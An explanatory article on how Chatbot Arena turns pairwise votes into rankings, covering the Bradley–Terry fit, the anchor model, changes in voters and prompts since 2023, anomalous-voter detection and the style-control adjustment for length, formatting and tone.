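# Changing Voters on Public Chatbot Leaderboards: What Rankings from Different Years Can Tell Us

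## How votes between two chatbots become a ranking

Chatbot leaderboards are public rankings of large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best known is Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models, read both answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score and a rank for every model. LMSYS, a research organisation, opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena. AI developers cite their positions on it. Because the votes go back to April 2023, they are also a record of how people have judged AI answers as the models improved. To compare a score from 2023 with one from 2026, readers need to know what the score measures.

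### One battle

Suppose a visitor asks for a four-line birthday poem for a beekeeper. The site draws two models and shows their poems side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting, and the models' names appear only after the vote. In 2023 and 2024, the period that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers, the page had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Each such comparison is called a battle. Arena's help page from November 2026, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, still describes the same sequence of prompt, two answers, vote and reveal.

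Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, explain its design in *Chatbot Arena*. They thought it would be hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading rubric, so they asked voters to compare two answers instead of grading each one. They supplied no prompts because they wanted questions that resemble real use. They also filtered out conversations that mention a model or company by name. Under the current rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote doesn't count if it is cast after the site reveals the models' names, and the site draws two new models after every vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

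A vote for A or B, called a decisive vote, is purely relative, so the winning answer may still be poor. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment that neither answer meets the visitor's standard of what is acceptable. LMSYS added that button on 29 April 2023, five days after the start of the public log of battles.

### From votes to scores

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, then

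P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give one half. Put another way, the logarithm of the odds that A wins is simply a − b.

Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so Arena estimates them with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row has +1 under one model, −1 under the other and zeros elsewhere, along with the result. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. An upset changes the estimates much more than an expected win does. Because the regression estimates all the strengths together, two models that never met can still receive comparable scores through shared opponents. Arena has since added terms for answer length and formatting, and weights that offset how often each model appears.

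The formula doesn't provide for ties, so LMSYS counted each one as half a win and half a loss. The notebook code reproduced in the tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) treats "both are bad" votes the same way, so a tie between two excellent poems has the same effect on the ratings as a "both are bad" vote on two useless ones.

The last step is a change of units. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post of May 2023, used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and the site kept the look of that scale when it changed the method:

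Arena score = 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) × strength + a constant

The factor 400 / ln 10 is about 174. The notebook's table of battles already includes the ln 10, because its entries are plus and minus ln 10 instead of plus and minus 1, so the remaining step is to multiply by 400 and add 1,000. Arena calls this step "purely cosmetic" because it doesn't change any predictions. It makes the scores easy to read, since a lead of D points now means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means odds of 10^0.25, or about 1.78, to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning (1.78 / 2.78).

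| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

With ties in the data, the last column means wins plus half the ties.

Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification because it assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that it fails systematically for closely related models. For example, Meta released Llama 3 70B together with the smaller Llama 3 8B. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, a lead of about 105 points, but their results against shared opponents imply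 60.3%, or 73 points. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so it matters more for reading exact gaps between models than for reading their ranks.

Arena ranks models by sorting their scores. Beside each rank it now prints a rank spread, the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. For instance, a model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The spread covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, but not changes in who votes or what they ask. Near the top, where gaps are small, very few votes can change the order. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence on the ranking, changed which model came first.

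### What an anchor model fixes

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, a − b. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every predicted win rate unchanged, so votes can't determine whether a model's score should be 1,200 or 1,700, and someone has to choose a reference point.

One option is to keep the average score of all models at 1,000. Suppose model A has a score of 1,100 and model B has 900, and a new model, C, turns out to be 200 points stronger than A. To bring the average back to 1,000, the scores must become 1,200 for C, 1,000 for A and 800 for B. A loses 100 points even though its record against B hasn't changed. If stronger models were added every season, the scores of all older models would keep falling in this way.

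An anchor model, whose score is fixed, prevents that. Arena chose mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, from the French company Mistral AI, and set its score at 1,114, according to Huang and colleagues. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents by their results in games, similarly holds the average rating of a set of unchanged baseline models constant so that adding new agents does not move the reference level.

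But the anchor fixes only one point on the scale, and the meaning of a 100-point lead over it still depends on the battles behind that lead. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo, itself a language model, judge the answers of two others. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 96.7% of the prompts about programming games in Python and on 53.3% of those asking for film recommendations. The samples are small and the judge was not a human voter, so these figures are only an illustration. If Llama 2 were the anchor, at 1,000, and the public's prompts were split evenly between these two topics, GPT-4 would win 75% of battles and score 1,191. If programming grew to four fifths of the prompts, GPT-4 would win 88% and score 1,346, even though neither model had changed and the anchor was still at 1,000.

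### One constant strength for each model

Arena's earliest rankings used Elo, which allows for change by updating a rating after every game. Recent games count for more, which suits chess players who improve or decline. LMSYS replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry method in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) explains that most language models are static after training and that the site can fit its full history of battles at once. The Bradley–Terry scores were much steadier, but the method assumes that a model's performance does not change and that the order of the games does not matter.

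Pooling votes from several years into one regression assumes that a model's strength relative to the others stays constant whoever votes and whatever they ask. Fixed weights (the numbers that training produces) don't guarantee this, because each vote also depends on the voter and the prompt. If relative strength does vary, the fitted score is an average over the mix of people and prompts that supplied the votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the target score over a fixed population of prompts and human preferences. When that population changes, the target changes too, and more votes do not help. In the example above, pooling equal numbers of votes from the two periods would give GPT-4 a score of about 1,258, which is not correct for either period.

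Arena acknowledges in its own description of its methods that the pooled score settles but does not adapt when the stream of votes changes. Updating the score after each vote would let it adapt, but then it would never settle.

### Five things that can change

At least five things may differ between any two dates. The first is the models, since a company can replace the system behind a product name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that by March 2026 the name grok-imagine-image had come to refer to a newer version, and Arena relabelled the older one with its date. The voters may also differ. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers in early 2024, while Arena now counts "everyday users" among its public. The prompts may differ, with the effects described above, and people may judge more or less strictly. The fifth is the platform, meaning its buttons, its way of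 drawing pairs, its filters and its statistics. In July 2025, for example, Arena strengthened the filter that discards surplus copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all submitted votes.

Changes in who votes and changes in how strictly people judge are easy to confuse because both can have the same effect on an average rating. A restaurant might use the same onion soup recipe for years while the soup's average rating falls from 4.5 stars to 4. The early customers may have been neighbours who love onion soup, and the later ones tourists who don't. Each person would give the same stars in either year, but the mix of people has changed. This is a composition change, a term that also covers changes in what people order or, on Arena, in what they ask. Or the same neighbours may still come but have since eaten better soup elsewhere, so they now give four stars to the soup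 they once gave five. This is standard drift, in which the same people judge the same thing more strictly. Telling the two apart requires the same customer and the same soup on both dates. Arena's nearest equivalent to the unchanged soup is a frozen pair, two models with fixed versions that voters compare repeatedly.

A stricter voter can still prefer the same one of two chatbots, so standard drift may well leave the order of a ranking unchanged. But it can change the gaps between scores, because the notebook code counts each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each chatbot. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles, B wins 30, and 10 end in "both are bad". A's share is then 65% and its lead is 108 points. If voters become stricter and a fifth of each chatbot's wins turn into rejections, A wins 48 battles, B wins 24, and 28 end in "both are bad". Voters who choose a winner still favour A by two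 to one, but A's share falls to 62% and its lead to 85 points.

Sources disagree about what these votes measure. Researchers call the quality behind a score its construct. Intelligence, for example, is the construct behind an IQ score, and people can agree on the score while disagreeing about the construct. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chiang and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, argues that such leaderboards instead measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions. We cannot tell from the vote count which interpretation is better, and the answer may change from year to year if the voters and their questions change.

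LMSYS ran into this difficulty within months of opening Arena. OpenAI had issued two dated versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, and on 27 June the service through which Arena reached GPT-4 switched automatically to the newer one. When LMSYS separated their votes that December, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. With that gap, the older model should win about 57% of the time. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: users, their prompts or their voting habits might have changed around July; the March version had never faced the models that joined later; or people really did prefer the March version. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes its results were holding up. That counts somewhat against the first two explanations, but LMSYS could check only because the old model was still available to run. Nobody has repeated the test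 for most later changes on the leaderboard, so it remains unclear whether they came from the models, the voters, the prompts, the strictness of judgment or the platform.

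## The first voters, 2023 to early 2024

LMSYS could not rule out that a change in its users had caused the gap between the two versions of GPT-4. It knew how many votes it had, when they came in and what languages people wrote in, but almost nothing about the people.

### Nine months of votes

The log starts on 24 April 2023. After a week LMSYS had 4,700 valid votes, mostly on English prompts. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) reported a total of 13,000 by 8 May, and its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported 42,000 by 19 June. In July, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* reported about 53,000 votes from 19,000 unique IP addresses. LMSYS announced more than 130,000 votes in December, and Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by 21 January 2024.

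| Date | Votes | Addresses or users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 4,700 | – |
| 8 May 2023 | 13,000 | – |
| 19 June 2023 | 42,000 | – |
| July 2023 | 53,000 | 19,000 |
| 7 December 2023 | 130,000 | – |
| 21 January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 |

Both user counts imply an average of slightly under three votes per person. By these totals, nearly half of all votes arrived in the last six weeks, at about 2,500 a day. Chiang and colleagues report 1,000 to 2,000 a day for those months, so the December and January totals may reflect different filters. They also report that voting spiked whenever LMSYS added models or updated the leaderboard. People who come to try a new release may differ from those who come in a quiet week, so the mix of voters could have shifted many times within the first year.

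English accounted for 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 and Chinese for 5%. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each had less than 2%. Prompt language affected the ranking from the start. When LMSYS split the votes by language in the second week, the model Koala did worse outside English and ChatGLM-6B, from Tsinghua University in China, did better. LMSYS attributed this to the models' training data.

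Prompts also grew longer over the first nine months. In the 33,000 conversations that LMSYS released from April to June 2023, the average prompt had 52 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the full set up to January 2024, the average was 95. Since the full set includes the early months, the later prompts must have averaged more than 95. A few people pasting in long documents could raise the average like this, so the increase doesn't prove that the typical question became harder.

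### What LMSYS knew about the voters

The first voters came to the site on their own. LMSYS didn't pay them, but it gave them free access to dozens of models. They could use the site without registering once they accepted terms of use that allowed LMSYS to release their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) says that LMSYS also published rankings regularly to keep people interested.

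Each record in the July 2023 release contains the names of the two models, the conversation, the vote, an anonymised user ID, the detected language, the time and tags for unsafe content. It has no field for age, country, occupation or expertise.

LMSYS told users apart by IP address, which doesn't reliably identify a person. Someone who votes at home and later on a phone may count as two users, and a university department that shares one address may count as one. Researchers can follow votes from the same address over time, but the person using it can change.

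A small minority of the people who used the site voted, so a description of its visitors may not fit its voters. The one million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected from April to August 2023, came from 210,479 addresses, while 19,000 addresses had voted by July. The later cut-off date explains only part of that difference. Many visitors never entered a battle, because the site also let people chat with a single model or pick two models by name.

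People often describe the early voters as technical enthusiasts. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most users were hobbyists and researchers, but they cited no survey. Half a year later Chiang and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, wrote only that they expected this to be the case. In the same month LMSYS (2024) wrote on a policy page that it believed an open platform would attract users who "accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users". That description is hard to reconcile with the first two, and none of the three is based on data about who the voters were.

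The prompts give some indirect evidence of who the first voters were. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics and found that most questions were about coding and software. This fits a technical crowd, but it fits ordinary users of the time nearly as well because, as they point out, a survey of ChatGPT users also found programming to be the most common use. Two of the 20 topics contained many near-identical prompts built on one template, which scripts may have submitted in bulk. I think the description of early voters as enthusiasts is plausible, but it's still a guess, based on the fact that most people didn't first encounter chatbots on a little-known research site with a leaderboard.

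### The case for trusting the votes

Chiang and colleagues knew that readers would doubt a ranking made by anonymous voters, so they tested the prompts, the votes and the voters separately.

*Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference* sorts the prompts by topic to show that no single kind of question dominated. A language model turned each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The list was then compressed to five numbers, and an algorithm grouped prompts with similar numbers, with at least 32 in each group. GPT-4-Turbo named each group after seeing ten examples. This produced 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions. The largest held about 1% of the prompts, and most held less than 0.5%.

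That is good evidence of variety, but the small shares depend partly on how finely the algorithm divides the prompts. Basic Python, Python games, SQL databases and multi-threading in C all count as separate topics, so programming as a whole could be a large share of the prompts even if no single topic exceeds 1%. The 600 topics also cannot be used to identify a trend. LMSYS clustered prompts for three publications between September 2023 and March 2024, and used a different model to represent the prompts each time, so any differences in topics may come from the method. To detect a change in the prompt mix, someone would have to sort early and late prompts into the same set of topics.

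The team also checked that the prompts could separate strong models from weak ones, using the comparison of GPT-4 with Llama 2 described earlier. One prompt asked which of two films came out first. Both models answered correctly, and the judge called a tie. Another asked for a Python function that prints a Christmas tree made of asterisks, and only GPT-4 succeeded. A prompt like this separates models only while some of them still fail it. By late 2026 the Christmas tree prompt would hardly separate two leading models, so a prompt mix that worked well in early 2024 can become less useful for ranking models even if the prompts stay the same.

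### Visitors against experts

To check the votes, the team needed judges whom readers would trust more than the voters. An earlier study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), had compared 3,000 Arena votes from 2,114 IP addresses with language models' verdicts. Its 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, judged answers to a separate set of 80 questions, so visitors and experts never judged the same battles.

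In a 2024 study, LMSYS compared visitors' votes with expert judgments on 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who saw the prompts and answers without the models' names. They had to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Visitors agreed with the two experts on 72.8% and 77.8% of the Llama battles, and the experts agreed with each other on 89.8%. For the GPT-3.5 battles, visitors agreed with the experts on 73.8% and 83.1%, and the experts agreed with each other on 79.4%. LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no correct answer, and most of the remaining gap between visitors and experts to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

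Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles whoever judged them. If a visitor and the first expert had ignored the answers in the Llama battles and picked GPT-4-Turbo at random at their usual rates, 81.2% and 89.4%, they would have agreed on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of the battles. That is slightly more than their actual agreement of 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between visitors and experts, agreement was roughly 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. These chance figures are rough because they ignore ties, which would lower them. Because both pairs of models were unevenly matched, the study offers little guidance on close contests near the top of the leaderboard.

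How often each judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo is more useful for comparing years. The leads in the table are those shares converted into points on the Arena scale.

| Judge | Wins over Llama 2 13B | Lead | Wins over GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 81.2% | 254 | 76.3% | 203 |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 370 | 82.5% | 269 |
| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 329 | 89.4% | 370 |

Everyone put GPT-4-Turbo first, but the student experts gave it a lead that was 66 to 167 points wider. If the site's visitors had gradually come to judge as these experts did, GPT-4-Turbo's lead would have grown by about 100 points with no change in any model. The experts judged the battles in a single round, so the study doesn't show whether visitors' judgements were moving towards theirs or away from them.

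### Looking for anomalous users

Some visitors typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish. To find them automatically, LMSYS compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and gave unusual votes low values. If 9 of 99 earlier voters had preferred the weaker model of a pair, another vote for it would receive a value of (1 + 9) / (99 + 1), or 0.10. LMSYS combined a user's values into one total with a standard formula, Fisher's method, and checked the total at five points in the user's first 100 votes. It chose the points at random so that a manipulator couldn't plan around them.

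The team tested this on 25 users it had picked by hand as anomalous and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. LMSYS reports results for two settings. The stricter one flagged 14 users, 13 of them anomalous, and missed the other 12 anomalous users. The looser one caught 21 of the 25 anomalous users but wrongly flagged 8 of the 25 normal ones. LMSYS describes the method as reaching 90% true positives, which here means that about nine in ten of the users flagged at the stricter setting were anomalous, although that setting found only about half of the anomalous users.

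The method works best on people who vote often. A visitor who votes three times has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching even one of the five checkpoints. Careless votes also look normal if they happen to match the majority. The calculation assumes that honest newcomers vote as earlier users did. If tastes changed, honest new voters would start to look anomalous, and a site that removed them would delete the evidence of the change.

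### From running updates to a single fit

Elo, LMSYS's first rating method, adjusts a model's rating after each battle by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is calculated from the two ratings before the battle. K sets the size of the step. Because each step starts from the latest ratings, the order of the battles matters. Suppose two models start with equal ratings, A wins the first 50 battles, and B wins the next 50. With K at 4, B finishes about 65 points ahead, although each has won half the battles. If neither model changed during the battles, B's lead could reflect a change in the voters or their prompts, or it could be chance.

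Elo also held the average rating at 1,000, which lets strong newcomers push older models down. In the second week, LMSYS added GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude and one open model. Vicuna-13B, LMSYS's own chatbot, fell from 1,169 to 1,083, and the nine original models lost 71 points on average. LMSYS said all the open models had dropped a bit because they were losing to the newcomers. This explanation fits eight of the nine, but StableLM rose by 48 points.

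LMSYS had trouble choosing K, because a large K lets new models climb quickly but makes every rating unstable, while a small K does the reverse. It eventually replayed the votes in 1,000 random orders and took its scores from the results. This made the ratings stable but removed the effect of when each vote was cast, so the scores had lost Elo's sensitivity to time before LMSYS stopped using that system.

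When LMSYS switched from Elo to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, it found that the average ratings were very similar under both methods and the order almost the same. The switch did improve the estimates of uncertainty, because the shuffled Elo scores had produced confidence intervals that were too wide, whereas the new intervals were narrower for models with more votes. Chiang and colleagues later explained that they switched because the new scores were better for statistical estimation.

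The new method assumes that models stay constant. LMSYS held the weights of most of them, but it acknowledged that companies might alter the models they hosted without notice, and it tried to request dated versions. For the same reason, it separated the votes for the two versions of GPT-4 at this point. It also separated the votes for the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 1,106 and 1,112. If the users changed around July, that change did not open a similar gap between the GPT-3.5 Turbo versions.

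Unlike running updates, the single fit also needs a steady mix of voters and prompts. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil report in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that they used running updates for RedTeam Arena, a side project that rates models, target phrases and players together. The main leaderboard kept the single fit.

The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing its pair. They did not correct for dates, so months with more votes count for more. More than three quarters of the votes up to January 2024 came after the July 2023 count. If a model collected votes at the same pace as the whole site, most of its score would come from those later voters, and LMSYS had no way of checking whether they judged the same way as the earlier ones.

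## Adjusting for length and formatting, from August 2024

By late August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model, and stood ten places above Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens with the question of why GPT-4o mini did so well and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. According to The Decoder, the engineer Andrej Karpathy had similar doubts. He found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday work, but it ranked much lower on the site, and small models with "little to no real-world knowledge" appeared near the top.

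LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding presentation, so that a model with long, neatly formatted answers might beat one with shorter but more accurate answers. This fits its earlier comparison of visitors with graduate students, which found that visitors sometimes overlooked factual errors. Someone who doesn't check the facts has to judge an answer partly by how it looks.

### How style control works

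Style control adds terms for presentation to the Bradley–Terry regression. Sports statisticians do something similar for home advantage, which *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives as an example of a factor specific to a match rather than a team. Answer length is likewise specific to a battle, since the same model may write the longer answer in one battle and the shorter one in another.

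LMSYS chose four features: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting. For each feature it calculates a relative difference between the two answers:

(A − B) / (A + B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but only in the second would a reader notice it. LMSYS then standardises the results, so that a value of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers. With z for these standardised differences and γ for their coefficients, the regression becomes

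log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The regression estimates the strengths and the four style coefficients together. It can separate them because answer lengths vary from battle to battle, even between the same two models. Suppose the answers of models A and B always differ in length by one standard deviation. A wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is longer and 48% of the others. In log-odds, these shares are 0.405 and −0.080. Their midpoint, 0.163, is A's lead at equal length, which equals 28 Arena points. The coefficient for length is 0.243, the distance from the midpoint to either figure. If A writes the longer answer nine times out of ten, it wins 58.8% of all its battles with B, and the unadjusted fit gives it a lead of 62 points, 34 more than the fit with style control.

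In practice all models share one coefficient per feature. LMSYS published three sets, depending on which features it included:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

These coefficients are in log-odds, like the models' strengths, so the same factor of about 174 converts them into Arena points. The formula that *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to rate chatbots trained by AI agents confirms this, because it applies the factor ln 10 to the models' scores but not to the style terms. A length difference of one standard deviation is therefore worth 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points. Between two equally strong models with the same formatting, an answer that is longer by this much should win 56% of the time. A difference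 of one standard deviation is worth about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text.

The adjustment changed the ranking as follows. Models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap, which is why four of these eight were tied for sixth before the adjustment.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
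| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

In LMSYS's separate ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but adjusting for all four features left it sixth overall and moved it up one place on hard prompts.

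LMSYS called length the dominant factor and the formatting effects second order, which is true of the coefficients but not of every change in rank. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it up eight. GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh when LMSYS adjusted for formatting alone, and adding length did not lower it further. A coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference, and a model can be far from typical in one feature. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so when the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include part of its effect. The coefficient for lists is then 0.111 instead of 0.031.

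### Tone, emoji and Llama 4 Maverick

By spring 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotional than older ones, and the team wanted to know whether this won votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

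| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Emoji made almost no difference. Cheerful answers did somewhat better than neutral ones, but if the tone features are scaled like the others, a one-standard-deviation increase in "very positive" adds only about 5 points, compared with 41 for length. In the raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 98 points. The raw lead is probably so much larger mainly because it isn't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The team attributes this to users who ask the chatbot to insult them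 and are disappointed when it stays polite.

When the adjustment also included tone and emoji, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell. The Llama model was already in dispute because it was not the version of Llama 4 Maverick whose weights Meta had just published. In a statement on 8 April 2025, reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 Llama 4 battles for public review, added the published version to the site and announced changes to its leaderboard policies.

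Developers had good reason to try this. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that people were now judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a related concern, overfitting to Arena by tuning a model on the site's own data.

Developers can change their models' style to suit voters' taste, which makes adjusted scores harder to compare over time. If voters like enthusiasm, later models will be more enthusiastic, and an adjustment for length and Markdown will miss the change. LMArena could add tone to the regression once it noticed the trend, but the new scores would not be comparable with those from August 2024, because adjusted scores are comparable only if they control for the same features.

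### The change of default in May 2025

At first, style control was an alternative view beside the ordinary ranking. According to *RSI Arena*, it has been the default since May 2025. The exact day is unclear because LMArena's relaunch announcement that month, *LMArena and The Future of AI Reliability*, mentions style control only as a feature of the site, and the official changelog doesn't start until 14 July.

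A series of headline scores copied before and after the change therefore mixes two different quantities. Mixtral, the anchor model, keeps its score, and every other model's score changes according to how its style differs from Mixtral's. If a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than Mixtral's, with similar formatting, its score drops by about 43 points at the switch, even with no new votes. If most newer models write longer and more heavily formatted answers than Mixtral, which dates from 2023, the switch also makes progress since then look smaller.

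The size of such a shift depends on the models. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten AI-trained chatbots from 365 points to 208. One of the ten usually gave very short answers, and its score rose by 91 points. The reference model, which NVIDIA itself had trained, lost 88 points.

Arena published the history of its leaderboards in *Arena Leaderboard Dataset* (2026), which provides a consistent series for recent years, with separate adjusted and unadjusted versions for text, images, search and documents. As an example of its use, Arena notes that the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A chart of scores over time should use one version throughout, and only the unadjusted version can go back to 2023, because LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024. Extending the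 adjusted version further back would require fitting the old votes again. Arena also changed the adjusted version in May 2026 by adding corrections for position and developer.

On 26 August 2025, Arena again made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which does not adjust for style, the default on its search leaderboard. Style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and Arena wanted to study the difference first. A search answer may be long because it quotes and cites its sources, and a voter may value that length for different reasons than the length of a poem. From that date the text and search leaderboards had different defaults, so a gap of 50 points did not mean the same on both.

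### Whether the adjustment removes substance

A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case style control removes part of the quality it is meant to isolate. LMSYS raised this objection itself, calling its analysis observational and giving the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. It planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

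Including a strength for every model doesn't solve the problem, because it accounts only for a model's average quality, and the same model answers some prompts better than others. If its best answers are also its longest, the coefficient for length includes some of the effect of quality. The regression then applies this coefficient to every difference in length, so a model that usually gives thorough answers loses points for their length.

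If style control mostly removes superficial preferences, the adjusted ranking should agree better than the unadjusted one with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) made this comparison for Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, using 137,113 decisive votes on French-language battles between 116 models. Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. On the live site, which uses a different adjustment and a different set of votes, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st.

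Many people would find GPT-5.3 more plausible in first place than in 47th, but that prior opinion doesn't validate the method. The benchmarks didn't support the method either. The table shows how closely each ranking agreed with three of the benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Also adjusted for length and language |
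|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven benchmarks the team tried, although each difference was small enough to be chance. The Epoch index, the broadest of the seven, didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved most on the live site, and a benchmark of difficult science questions doesn't measure everything a user might reasonably want. Still, two years after LMSYS introduced style control, this is a fairly direct test of whether such an adjustment brings a ranking closer to ability, and the team found no sign that it does. *RSI Arena* reported a similar result with only ten models. The correlation between benchmark progress and human ratings was 0.73 without style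 control and 0.72 with it.

The effect of length also depends on how long the answers already are. Zilinskas and colleagues split their battles at the median length. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among the longer ones. This is what one would expect if voters mainly want a complete answer, because a short answer may leave out something they need, while adding to a long one seldom helps much.

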